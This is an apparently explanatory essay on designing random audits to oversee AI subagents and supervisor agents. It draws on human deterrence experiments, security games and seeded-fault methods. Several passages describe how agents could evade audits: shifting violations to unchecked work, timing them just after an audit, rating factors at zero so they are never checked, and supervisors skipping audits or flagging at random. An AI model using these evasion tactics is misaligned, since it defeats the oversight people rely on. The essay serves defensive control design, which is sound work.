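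Accuracy matters because penalties in training affect every copy. One way to improve it is to require a second, independent audit before imposing a penalty. If both audits have to report the violation, the detection power falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. The deterrence threshold becomes

1 / (0.64 × 10 − 0.0025 × 9),

or about 15.7%. The overseer then carries out about 165 audits a day instead of 132, including the second ones, but penalizes sound work only about 0.4 times a day instead of 6.6. Two copies of one auditor model might make the same mistakes, so the second audit should come from a different model or a person.

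An overseer that can run frequent audits should prefer them to a larger penalty. A larger penalty with fewer audits would save resources if the subagents understood and believed the threat. But if penalties work mainly through training, raising the penalty from 9 to 99 and cutting audits to match would leave a tenth as many audit results to train on, and each penalty, including mistaken ones, would have a much larger effect on the model.

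## How far partial auditing deters people and firms

The deterrence threshold implies that an agent violates below a certain audit rate and complies above it. Governments and companies have tested how people respond when the rate changes, in several cases by choosing at random who faced a higher rate. More audits usually reduced violations, but how much depended heavily on what auditors could prove and what happened to those caught.

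### Raising the audit rate

The largest change in audit rate comes from Indonesia. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a road with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly selected whole subdistricts, containing 283 of the villages, and officials in those villages learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

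To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft.

In villages with the usual audit rate, 27.7% of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so it just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference shrank to 4.8 points when Olken compared only similar subdistricts. On a broader measure of missing money that included culverts and retaining walls, villages that expected an audit were about nine points lower in both comparisons. Villages that auditors had already visited during construction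 did no better than those still waiting for their audit, so the threat itself seems to have reduced the theft.

A much smaller increase in audit risk had a proportionally larger effect in Brazil, where the federal government chooses municipalities by public lottery and audits their use of federal money. In 2009, it drew 120 municipalities and told their mayors that auditors would visit 30 of the 120 a year later, which made their annual audit risk 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) compared those 30 with 90 municipalities that auditors visited under the ordinary lottery at about the same time.

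| Finding by the auditors | At about 5% audit risk | Change at 25% audit risk, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 | −25 to −5 |
| Audited money involved in corrupt purchases | 18% | −10 | −17 to −4 |
| Households that health workers visited less than once a month | 50% | About 0 | −21 to +21 |
| Households receiving the wrong cash benefit for their income | 14% | About 0 | −6 to +7 |

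Corruption in purchasing fell by roughly half, while the missing money in Olken's villages fell by about 30%. The two results can't be combined into a single curve because the penalties and measures differed. The Brazilian figures include some purchases that broke the rules but weren't proven to involve theft, such as those that officials split into smaller lots to avoid open bidding. Zamboni and Litschig also cannot rule out that officials shifted corruption to money that federal auditors do not check, or postponed it until the audit risk fell again.

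An American company that raised money for charities by telephone tested lower rates, including zero. It paid its callers a bonus for pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. To prevent this, the company phoned back a sample of the supposed donors and deducted the pledges they denied. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the company wanted to know how few it could make. At four of its 16 sites, it checked 25% of pledges but told callers and their supervisors only some of the results, so that the audit rate appeared to vary and sometimes to be zero.

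In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) found that after a week in which callers saw no audits, suspicious pledges per 100 verified ones rose by about three, compared with an average of two over the whole period. Changes between higher audit rates had weaker but still statistically significant effects. Most of the benefit in this company seems to have come from having some visible checks instead of none.

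### When an audit leads to no penalty

Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money still went missing in Olken's villages. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and did not prove theft. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. The main sanction was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that audits would reduce the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

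The audit rate in these villages was 100%, but deterrence also depends on detection power, here the chance that an audit produces evidence somebody will act on, and this was apparently low.

Zamboni and Litschig explain their results in a similar way. Brazilian officials must document every purchase, so an audit can produce evidence for a court, and fraud can lead to prison. A health worker who fails to turn up risks at most losing the job, and auditors have little evidence except what patients tell them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish that audits failed to improve health services, because the confidence interval for health visits is wide enough to include an improvement as large as the one in purchasing.

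Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide stronger evidence that auditing can fail to deter. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 960 plants in which the state's environmental regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group, assigning the extra inspections at random. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but the plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

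One reason was that the regulator could not simply fine a plant in proportion to its violation. It could close the plant or have its electricity cut off, but it mostly kept these sanctions for extreme polluters, such as plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. L was therefore close to zero for a plant slightly over the limit, which had little to fear however often inspectors came.

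The other reason was that the regulator already had a rough idea which plants polluted most. When it chose its own targets, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, so they led to meaningful penalties less often. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

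Random audits would probably compare better with targeted ones where the overseer knows less. A factory stays in one place and may pollute for years, so inspectors have time to learn about it. An overseer with a new model may have no such knowledge. But if the overseer, like the regulator, is willing to penalize only extreme failures, doubling the audit rate will do little about ordinary violations.

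### When other records already prevent cheating

Audits can also have no effect because there is little cheating left to deter. Zamboni and Litschig explain the results for Brazil's cash benefits this way. Neighbors and local administrators can easily see how many children a family has and roughly how well off it is, so most families reported honestly without the extra audits.

Danish tax records show the same thing more clearly. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said there was a 50% chance of one.

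The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and others had reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Past audits and letters threatening an audit both led people to declare significantly more of this self-reported income. The letters had a larger effect on people who were told they would certainly be audited. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that third parties had reported, since they had almost no opportunity to hide it.

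People who would lose from a violation can provide a similar check. In another part of the Indonesian experiment, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. Missing wage money fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, but the amount of missing materials did not change. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their wages. A thinner road harmed the whole village, so each villager could leave the complaining to others.

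### Learning the audit rate from experience

People often have to guess how likely an audit is, and a past audit may change their guess. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) studied municipalities that Brazil's audit lottery had drawn more than once. In each lottery, it compared municipalities facing their first audit with those that had already had one. Both groups had the same chance of selection, but auditors found about 8% fewer acts of corruption in the second group, a statistically significant difference. Mismanagement was only about 2% lower, with a standard error of four percentage points.

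Mayors did not know how many audit lotteries the government would hold in future, and Avis and colleagues think they revised their estimates of the audit rate after an audit of their own municipality or a nearby one. Each past audit of a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in places with local television. Without local media, a neighbor's audit had no detectable effect. Mayors may also have learned about the consequences of an audit, because a past audit raised the chance of a later police operation or conviction by about 20%.

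The telephone callers learned from what they got away with. When the company detected a suspicious pledge but did not tell the caller, that caller made an average of 1.27 more suspicious pledges the following week. Suspicious pledges that the company did report to the caller were not associated with such an increase. This difference makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects habitual cheating, although the company did not assign callers to sites at random. An audit that catches a violation may therefore have no deterrent effect if the person responsible never hears about it.

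### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have found that the chance of getting caught usually matters more than the severity of the punishment, whereas Becker's argument treats the two as interchangeable. Daniel Nagin, one of the researchers in the telephone study, concluded in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than a harsher punishment, and that lengthening already long prison sentences adds little. A later review, *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), found strong evidence that more police reduce crime and weaker evidence that harsher sanctions do.

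One possible reason is that the last years of a long sentence are far in the future, and many offenders pay little attention to events that distant. Offenders may also not know what the sentence is. Neither reason would necessarily apply to an agent that reads a clear statement of the penalty just before it acts.

Much of the evidence about certainty also comes from studies of visible police, whose presence can prevent crimes. Nagin distinguishes this role from catching offenders afterwards, for which the evidence is weaker. A random audit of finished work is more like catching offenders afterwards, so the experiments with taxpayers and local officials are better evidence about audits than studies of street patrols.

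In one of those settings, certainty and severity appear to matter about equally. Avis and colleagues used the Brazilian data to model mayors' behavior and simulate policy changes. Raising the perceived audit probability by a tenth reduced corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and by 9.3% among second-term mayors. Raising the legal costs of corruption by a tenth reduced it by about 9.8%. But the model assumes that mayors weigh expected costs and benefits, so it can't be used to test whether they tend to ignore severe but unlikely penalties.

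The criminological evidence mostly concerns making severe penalties even more severe. It doesn't imply that certain detection deters without any penalty, and the evidence from the factories in Gujarat suggests that it doesn't. An overseer whose penalties rarely apply should fix that before adding audits, but once penalties are large enough to matter, additional effort should usually go to audits.

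### Monitoring and goodwill

Checking people's work can also make them less willing to do more than the minimum. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one group of students 120 points each and let them pass some on to a partner, who received two points for each point given. The partner could first demand a minimum of 10 points or leave the amount up to the student. Students gave an average of about 23 points when the partner set no minimum and about 17.5 when the partner set one. Many apparently took the demand as a sign of distrust.

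Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated two versions of the experiment four times, with 476 students in all, and its results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still reduced some students' generosity, but usually not by enough to cancel its benefits. A guaranteed minimum also differs from a random audit because it limits what people can choose instead of checking what they chose.

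At the telephone company, many callers did not cheat more when the audits seemed to stop. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, those who did cheat more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. This suggests that good treatment can replace some monitoring, although callers more inclined to cheat may also have been more inclined to resent their employer. The experiment cannot show whether people work better when an employer openly trusts them, because the company kept the reduction in audits secret.

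### Applying the results to AI agents

Some of these findings depend on what an audit can reveal, so they should also hold for AI agents. A record of the commands a subagent has run can serve the same purpose as an employer's report to the Danish tax authority. If the subagent reports that it ran a test, a program can check that claim against the record for every task. The overseer can then save its audits for questions that no record can settle, such as whether the test was sensible. The record has to come from a system that the subagent cannot alter.

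An AI agent might also shift its violations to whatever the auditors don't check. In Olken's villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road when an audit was due, compared with an average of 30% for all households. The auditors did not check who was hired. Olken sees this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with favoritism. Subagents could shift in a similar way without planning to deceive, if training penalizes the violations that audits cover and rewards everything else that saves effort.

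The sizes of the human effects probably don't carry over to subagents. Mayors remembered their audits and heard about others on the radio, which a subagent with a fresh context cannot do. Shame at a village meeting and the fear of losing an election have no obvious counterpart for a subagent. People also differ, so their average response to a higher audit rate is gradual. If their deterrence thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 25%, raising the audit rate from 10% to 15% deters another quarter of them. The subagents in the running example all have a threshold of 13.2%, so the same increase would deter all of them, or none if they misjudged the rate in the same way.

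It is less clear whether AI agents share the human tendency to respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity. In people, impatience and ignorance of the penalty may explain much of this tendency. Frequent mild fines also worked better in the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, but probably because rare large fines added noise to training. It is even less clear whether AI agents would resent control as people do, although a language model trained on human writing might imitate that resentment.

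## Dividing the audit budget among unequal subagents

So far, every subagent in the running example has had the same deterrence threshold. In practice, subagents do different jobs, so they differ in how much they could gain from a violation and in how easily an audit would find it. If the budget covers enough audits, the overseer can audit each subagent at the rate that deters it. Otherwise, the best division depends on whether each subagent decides separately or one adversary can choose where to attack.

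### When the budget is large enough

Suppose 30 of the 100 subagents could gain 2 from a violation instead of 1, and audits of another 10 find only half of violations. The threshold formula, G / (d(G + L) − fL), gives a separate audit rate for each group.

| Subagents | Gain (G) | Detection power (d) | Deterrence threshold | Audits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with ordinary work | 1 | 0.8 | 13.2% | 79 |
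| 30 with more to gain | 2 | 0.8 | 24.0% | 72 |
| 10 whose work is hard to check | 1 | 0.5 | 22.0% | 22 |

The total is 173 audits a day. A single rate for everyone would have to be 24%, the highest of the three thresholds, and would take 240 audits.

The saving depends on good estimates of each group's gain. An overseer that underestimates a group's gain may set an audit rate that deters nobody in the group, so it should add a larger margin where its estimate is less certain. It also has to tell each group its own rate, because a subagent told only the average of 17% might violate when its true rate is 24%.

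### Concentrating scarce audits

Suppose all 100 subagents have the original threshold of 13.2%, but the overseer can run only 80 audits a day. Spreading them evenly over 1,000 tasks gives an audit rate of 8%. At that rate, a subagent gains 0.36 on average from a violation and loses 0.036 on average to false alarms when it works honestly, so every subagent does better by violating. If they all violate on every task, the audits catch 64 violations, and the overseer loses 46,880 a day.

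If the same 80 audits covered only 60 subagents, at a rate of 13.3%, those 60 would comply. The other 40 would violate on all 400 of their tasks, and the overseer would lose 20,080. An audit that only catches a violation saves 0.8 × 50 = 40, while an audit that helps deter a whole group saves about 375.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, made this argument about police deterring speeding and teachers getting students to study. He concluded that incentives should be concentrated when people find it hard to do what is wanted. Teachers whose students find learning hard should therefore announce exactly what the test will cover. If the test could cover anything, the incentive would be too weak to make these students study any of the material.

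*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) derives the best policy for police who want to minimize crime. Its opening example has 100 citizens, half with brown eyes and half with blue. Half of the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, half the population commits a crime. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, the crime rate falls to a quarter.

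In the general model, a citizen gains x from a crime and faces a penalty T with probability p, so the citizen commits the crime if x is greater than pT. If F is the distribution of x among citizens, the crime rate is 1 − F(pT). Dividing people into two groups with different values of p gives a weighted average of two points on this curve, which lies on the straight line between them. A crackdown therefore helps wherever such a line runs below the curve. Two groups are always enough, because a line between two points on the curve can match or beat any result from three groups.

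If instead each increase in policing deters fewer people than the last, everyone should face the same rate. Identical subagents all violate below a threshold rate of 13.2% and none do above it, so the best policy splits them between a rate of zero and the threshold, which gives the 60–40 division. If thresholds were spread evenly between 5% and 25%, a uniform rate of 8% would deter 15% of the subagents. Auditing 32% of them at a rate of 25% would use the same budget and deter that entire 32%, so concentrating would still help, but by less.

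The theory also implies that an overseer with a slightly larger budget should cover more subagents at the same audit rate. In the running example, one more audit a day covers about 7.5 more tasks.

Belgian police seem to have behaved this way. Between 2000 and 2003, they announced when they would check for speeding on a given section of highway, in periods of six hours. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that a driver's chance of being monitored was 20% to 24% during these periods and below 2% otherwise. From 2000 to 2002, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled. They announced checks about five times as often, but the chance of being monitored during an announced period stayed about the same.

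The announcements reduced speeding by 2% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. But the police did not try spreading the same checks evenly, so the data can't show that crackdowns worked better.

### Choosing whom to cover

When subagents differ, the overseer should cover those for whom an audit prevents the most harm. If H is the harm from a violation and q* is the subagent's threshold, each audit used for deterrence prevents H/q* in harm. For the 60 subagents with ordinary work, this is 50/0.132, or about 377. For the 30 with more to gain, it is only about 209 if their violations do the same harm. An overseer with 80 audits should then cover the 60 and leave those with more to gain uncovered. The order reverses if a violation by a subagent with more to gain does at least 1.8 times as much harm.

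The uncovered subagents violate, as they would have under the even rate of 8%. With no audits, they also have no reason to prefer a small violation to a large one. The overseer should therefore give them the work where a violation does the least damage, and keep a monitor on it. If a task is worth less than 50 to the overseer, leaving it undone is better than giving it to a subagent that will violate.

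The subagents have to know which of them are covered, and only the result of each draw should stay secret. If the overseer also kept the list of covered subagents secret, each subagent would see only an 8% chance of an audit, and none would be deterred.

Eeckhout and colleagues also assume that people cannot easily move between groups, which in their example are defined by eye color, but AI agents may be able to. A covered subagent that can start other subagents could pass the risky part of its job to one that nobody audits. Coverage should therefore follow the task through every further delegation.

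Training creates another risk when the subagents share one model. If the uncovered work counts toward training, violations in that work earn full reward, and the next version of all 100 subagents may commit more violations. The overseer can avoid this by training only on work from the covered group, though the model may then still behave badly when told in its instructions that it is uncovered.

### One adversary with several targets

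Leaving some work uncovered is much more dangerous if a single adversary can choose where to strike. Suppose a subagent has a job with three tasks and will commit one violation, on whichever task pays best. It could gain 11 from task A, 6 from task B and 1 from task C. With the usual penalty and detection power, and no false alarms, an audit rate of q leaves a violation worth

G − q · 0.8(G + 9).

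The overseer can run an average of 0.75 audits per job and should use them to make the subagent's best remaining option as unattractive as possible. It first raises the audit rate on the most tempting task until that task is only as attractive as the next one. It then raises both rates together, keeping the two tasks equally attractive, until the budget runs out.

| Step | Task A | Task B | Task C | Audits per job |
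|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | Rate 0%, worth 11 | Rate 0%, worth 6 | Rate 0%, worth 1 | 0 |
| Lower A to the level of B | Rate 31%, worth 6 | Rate 0%, worth 6 | Rate 0%, worth 1 | 0.31 |
| Lower A and B together | Rate 50%, worth 3 | Rate 25%, worth 3 | Rate 0%, worth 1 | 0.75 |

Task C needs no audits, because the subagent already prefers violating on the other two tasks. If the overseer audited all three tasks at 25%, a violation on task A would still be worth 7. If it instead audited task A at 69%, enough to deter any violation there, the subagent would switch to task B, where a violation would still be worth more than 5.

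*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) uses this idea in an algorithm called ORIGAMI. In a security game, a defender commits to a random schedule of guards or patrols, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. Los Angeles International Airport used a schedule based on such a game. ORIGAMI sorts the targets by how attractive they are without protection and adds them one at a time, as in the table, so it can handle very many targets.

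Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, give a formula for the result. If B is the budget and bᵢ is the amount by which a certain audit would reduce the value of violating on task i, the value left on every covered task is

u = (Σ Gᵢ/bᵢ − B) / Σ (1/bᵢ),

where the sums include only the covered tasks. Here b is 16 for task A and 12 for task B, so u is (0.6875 + 0.5 − 0.75) / (1/16 + 1/12) = 3. To deter the subagent completely, the overseer would need about 1.31 audits per job.

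In their game, where the inspector does not commit in advance, a larger budget can make the inspector worse off. Once the extra inspections make the first sites no more tempting than the next one, the violator spreads its violations to that site too, and the inspector is less likely to inspect a site where a violation occurs. An overseer that commits to its audit rates can avoid this by leaving the extra audits unused.

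An adversary that finds tasks A and B equally attractive might choose the one that does more harm. The overseer can discourage this by auditing that task slightly more often.

In the audit games of Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), as Das and colleagues describe them, the leader faces a single agent and can adjust the punishment as well as the inspections. In the three-task example, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 would reduce the value of the best violation from 3 to about 0.5 with the same number of audits, but it would also make false alarms more damaging.

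The crackdown model better fits a hundred subagents that start with fresh contexts and cannot communicate, since deterring one from a violation does not lead another to commit it. The single-adversary model better fits one subagent with many chances to violate, or an attacker who has gained control of several subagents. It may also fit the effects of training, which reinforces whichever violation earns the most reward.

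### Auditing the claims that pay best

The model of benefit claims by Das and colleagues combines many separate agents with a choice of target. Each agent has a true type, such as a level of savings, but may claim another. A claim of type k earns pay(k). The principal audits such claims with probability pₖ, and an audit always exposes a false claim and imposes the penalty pen(k). A false claim is therefore worth

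pay(k) − pₖ · pen(k).

All liars prefer the claims for which this value is highest. An agent lies if that highest value exceeds what it would get by reporting its true type, so the agents that lie are those that would get little by telling the truth.

The principal should therefore make the tempting claims about equally attractive to liars, as in the three-task example. If it allows lying to be worth u, it audits each claim k that pays at least u at a rate of (pay(k) − u)/pen(k) and doesn't audit the rest. Suppose three claims pay 1, 2 and 3, and each carries a penalty of 4. To make everyone honest, the principal has to reduce the value of lying to just below 1, which takes audit rates slightly above 25% for the second claim and 50% for the third. It can leave the first claim almost unaudited, because nobody gains by making it falsely.

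The main theorem shows that the principal can get arbitrarily close to the best result by comparing a short list of such policies, each defined by the lowest type that tells the truth and the claim that the others make falsely. With m types, the computing time grows only as m². A second theorem covers a principal that does not know how common each type is. This principal can try the listed policies over many rounds and learn which work, and its average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks toward zero. A similar algorithm maximizes the combined welfare of the principal and the agents.

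The best policy sometimes allows false claims. In simulations with three types, when most agents had the highest type, the principal did best by letting everyone claim it, because preventing the few false claims would have required auditing many true ones.

With a fixed budget, there is a point below which honesty collapses. If everyone makes the highest claim, B audits spread over n agents give each a B/n chance of an audit. Das and colleagues prove that universal claims of the highest type are an equilibrium under every possible policy if B is at most

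n · (pay for the highest claim − pay for the next highest) / penalty.

With the payments above and 1,000 agents, this is 250 audits. With fewer audits, the principal gets the best worst-case result by using them all on the highest claim.

The result assumes that the principal treats agents who make the same claim alike, which rules out crackdowns. Announcing audits for a randomly chosen half of the agents, for example, might still keep that half honest. The model also leaves out false alarms and missed violations, and Das and colleagues list noisy audits and small numbers of agents as open problems. Even so, the formula implies that if a subagent earns more reward for reporting that all tests pass than for reporting partial success, the overseer should audit the first kind of report more often.

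### Random and targeted placement

Deterrence is only one reason to audit some work more than the rest. An error early in a project can spoil everything built on it, so an overseer may want to find it before other agents use the result. *BRA-Audit* chooses audits for this purpose. It gives each piece of work a weight:

rounds since the last audit of its author × (1 + number of later pieces that depend on it).

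It then repeatedly picks the audit that removes the most unchecked weight from the network, until the budget runs out. The auditor reads everything since the previous checkpoints, and if it finds a problem, the system discards and redoes the affected work.

To compare this method with random audit placement, the researchers instructed 20% of the agents to corrupt their team's work. Both methods audited 40% of the candidate points.

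| Task | Score without corrupted agents | Score with no audits | Random placement | BRA-Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.920 | 0.393 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Generating research ideas | 0.897 | 0.377 | 0.821 | 0.902 |

Targeting raised the score by 0.040 on reasoning and by 0.081 on research ideas while using a similar number of tokens. But random audits alone produced 91% of the improvement on reasoning and 85% on research ideas. In a separate test on coordination tasks, removing the time since the last audit from the weight lowered the score from 0.821 to 0.758, and removing the count of dependent work instead lowered it to 0.793.

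More auditing also produced more false alarms. In teams with no corrupted agents, the auditors raised none at a 20% audit rate, but wrongly flagged 12% of reasoning cases and 16% of research cases when they audited everything.

The experiment does not show which method would work better against agents that adapt to the audit schedule. The corrupted agents followed fixed instructions to sabotage the task, and the paper describes no way for them to learn the schedule or adjust to it. BRA-Audit chooses by ranking, so an agent that knew the rule and the audit history could often predict the next audit. It could wait until just after it was audited, when its weight is lowest, or put the violation in a piece of work that little else depends on. The system always audits the agent that produces the final result, but other agents could exploit times when an audit is less likely. Random placement would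 leave them no time when they could be sure of avoiding one.

An overseer could keep much of the benefit by turning the weights into probabilities. It would more often audit influential work and work that has gone unchecked for a long time, but every piece would have some chance of selection. This also reduces the reward for staying just below a cutoff. Wang and colleagues found weak signs of a model staying just below the cutoff when they trained it under targeted audits.

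### When an honest report attracts an audit

Targeting can also backfire if it relies on what agents say about their own work. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. An auditor tests a rating by changing that part of the input three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and the result.

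With only three tests, even an accurate rating usually loses points. Suppose a part changes the answer half the time. Three tests can't give exactly one half, so an honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average. If the auditor checks parts in proportion to their ratings, the model can avoid this loss by rating the part at zero, because the auditor will then never check it.

The simulated agent mentioned earlier shows how large the effect can be. In 4,000 cases with proportional audits, it rated 37% of the factors at zero. With an added bonus for each factor it reported, it exaggerated factors that had no influence. When audits did not depend on the ratings, all its reports were truthful. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that did not depend on the ratings made about 98% of its reports truthful, without increasing the total number of audits. Two other scoring rules gave almost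 the same result.

A 10% reserve is not always enough. If every factor truly had an influence of one half, an honest report would lose 0.083 per audit. A report of all zeros would lose 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 per audit, but would face only the reserved share of the audits. The honest report would therefore lose less overall only if that share were above 25%. The reserved share has to be larger when audits of honest reports are noisier.

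The same problem can arise when an overseer encourages subagents to flag doubts about their work. Suppose it audits half of the tasks that a subagent flags and none of the others. A subagent that flags a doubt about sound work then loses an average of 0.5 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.225 to false alarms, but it would lose nothing by staying silent. If the overseer also audits unflagged tasks at a rate q and penalizes a concealed doubt like any other violation, a subagent that conceals a doubt loses an average of 0.8 × 9 × q. Flagging is then the better choice once q exceeds about 3.1%.

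### A random floor with targeted audits on top

These results favor a mixed rule. The overseer gives every task a small minimum probability of being audited, which the subagent cannot reduce, and spends the rest of the budget where the temptation to misbehave, the potential harm or the monitor's suspicion is greatest. This minimum serves the same purpose as the random sample that backs up a monitor.

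When audits are scarce, however, a floor takes audits away from the group that the overseer could deter. Suppose the overseer with 80 audits a day sets a floor of 2% on all 1,000 tasks, which uses 20 audits. The covered subagents still need a total rate of 13.3%, or 11.3 percentage points above the floor, so the remaining 60 audits cover only 53 subagents instead of 60. The seven no longer covered commit 70 more violations a day, which adds 3,500 in losses. The floor catches seven or eight violations among the uncovered subagents, which reduces losses by less than 400.

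That is a large loss if the overseer's figures are right. With identical subagents, the best policy is not to audit the uncovered group at all. But Eeckhout and colleagues point out that a zero rate is not generally best when people differ, because a low rate may still deter those with little to gain. In the running example, a floor of 2% deters any violation worth less than about 0.14 to the subagent. The floor also protects against mistakes in the estimated thresholds. An overseer that never audits 40 of its subagents cannot find out whether they are more honest than it assumed or their violations do more harm.

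A smaller floor may be enough for that. At 0.5%, the overseer would use five audits a day and deter about 58 subagents instead of 60. It would audit about two of the uncovered tasks each day, or roughly 60 in a month, which is enough to tell whether violations there are rare or routine.

The conflict disappears once the budget is large enough to deter everyone. With 200 audits a day, the overseer could give every task a 15% chance of being audited, which is above the threshold, and still have 50 audits left for the work that looks most suspicious or that most other work depends on.

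## Dividing the audit budget across levels of the hierarchy

The overseer in the running example needs about 133 audits a day to deter all 100 subagents. If it has time for only 30, it could delegate the audits to the five supervisor agents. It should first spend enough time testing the supervisors to make sure they carry out their audits honestly, then use any remaining time for skip-level audits, in which it examines a subagent's work itself.

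### Auditing directly or through supervisors

An overseer that does all the auditing doesn't have to trust anyone else's report, but its workload grows in proportion to the system. De Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, prove this for online workers who each evaluate k items. A worker chooses an error probability e, and each item takes effort h(e), which rises as e falls. The supervisor checks one of the worker's items with probability p and charges C for a wrong answer. The worker then keeps its error probability below a target ε if

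p > k · |h′(ε)| / C,

where |h′(ε)| measures how much more effort a further small reduction in errors would take. The size of the workforce does not appear in the condition, so the supervisor has to check the same share of workers however many there are. In the running example, ten times as many tasks would require ten times as many audits.

An overseer working alone with 30 audits a day would reach an audit rate of 3%, which is too low to deter any subagent. If it concentrated its audits on part of the work, it could deter about 22 subagents.

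The supervisors could do all 133 audits if each did about 27. But if they skipped half, about 66, and reported that they found nothing, the effective audit rate would fall to about 6.6%, below the deterrence threshold for all 100 subagents. If every subagent then violated on every task, the overseer would lose about 47,000 a day. With a planned rate of 20%, the supervisors could skip almost a third of their audits before deterrence failed.

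### Why re-checking is not enough

When the subagents comply, repeating some of the supervisors' audits is a poor way for the overseer to check that the supervisors did them. If the work is sound, a supervisor that examined it carefully will usually report no problems, as will one that never opened it, and the overseer's own audit will confirm both reports.

A real violation could expose a skipped audit, but violations would have to be very common to keep the supervisors working. Suppose an audit costs a supervisor 1 in effort, and it loses 25 if the overseer finds a violation that it missed. The overseer re-checks 30 of the 133 audits, or about 22.6%. If a share v of tasks contains a violation, skipping an audit raises the supervisor's expected penalty by

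0.226 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 25 × v.

One 0.8 is the chance that a careful audit would have found the violation, and the other is the chance that the re-check finds it. The expression reaches 1 only when v is about 28%. If violations are rarer than that, the supervisors do better by skipping audits, so the inspection game recurs one level higher.

False alarms can help the overseer tell whether a supervisor is checking tasks carefully. A careful supervisor wrongly flags about 5% of sound tasks, so it has only about a 0.1% chance of flagging nothing in five days. But a lazy supervisor could avoid suspicion by occasionally flagging a task at random.

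Re-checks work better when an audit's result varies even if the audited work is sound. For example, the overseer could ask a supervisor to rerun a simulation with a particular random seed and report the output to several digits. A supervisor that skipped the rerun would have to guess the number.

### Seeded faults

When audits produce no such number, the overseer can plant errors in some of the work and see whether the supervisors report them. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains the economics of these seeded faults with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can collect it without counting. A flat wage also gives him no reason to count.

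To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage. Rahman notes that organizations already do similar things. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and retailers send mystery shoppers to test their staff.

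Suppose the overseer in the running example plants faults in 5% of the tasks that the supervisors audit. A supervisor that skips all 27 of its audits and reports no violations misses at least one fault with probability

1 − 0.95^27,

which is about 75% a day. A careful supervisor finds only 80% of the faults, so it also misses at least one on about 24% of days. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of skipping. The overseer should impose a moderate penalty for each missed fault instead of replacing a supervisor after the first one.

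Skipping one audit saves 1 in effort and raises the chance of missing a fault from 1% to 5%. The penalty per missed fault therefore has to be at least

1 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 25.

If the overseer planted faults in only 1% of the audited tasks, the penalty would have to be 125. If the penalty were capped at 9, the overseer would have to plant faults in about 14% of them. In Rahman's model, too, the payments that keep the monitor honest grow without limit as planted errors become rarer.

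A supervisor could also avoid every miss by reporting a violation on every task without looking. To prevent this, the overseer has to re-check the reports and penalize false ones. Suppose the overseer always judges correctly whether a reported fault is real, which is easier than searching for an unknown one. The penalty per false report then has to be at least about 1.4. But careful supervisors raise false alarms too, and penalizing these makes auditing slightly less attractive, so the penalty per missed fault has to rise from 25 to at least about 27.

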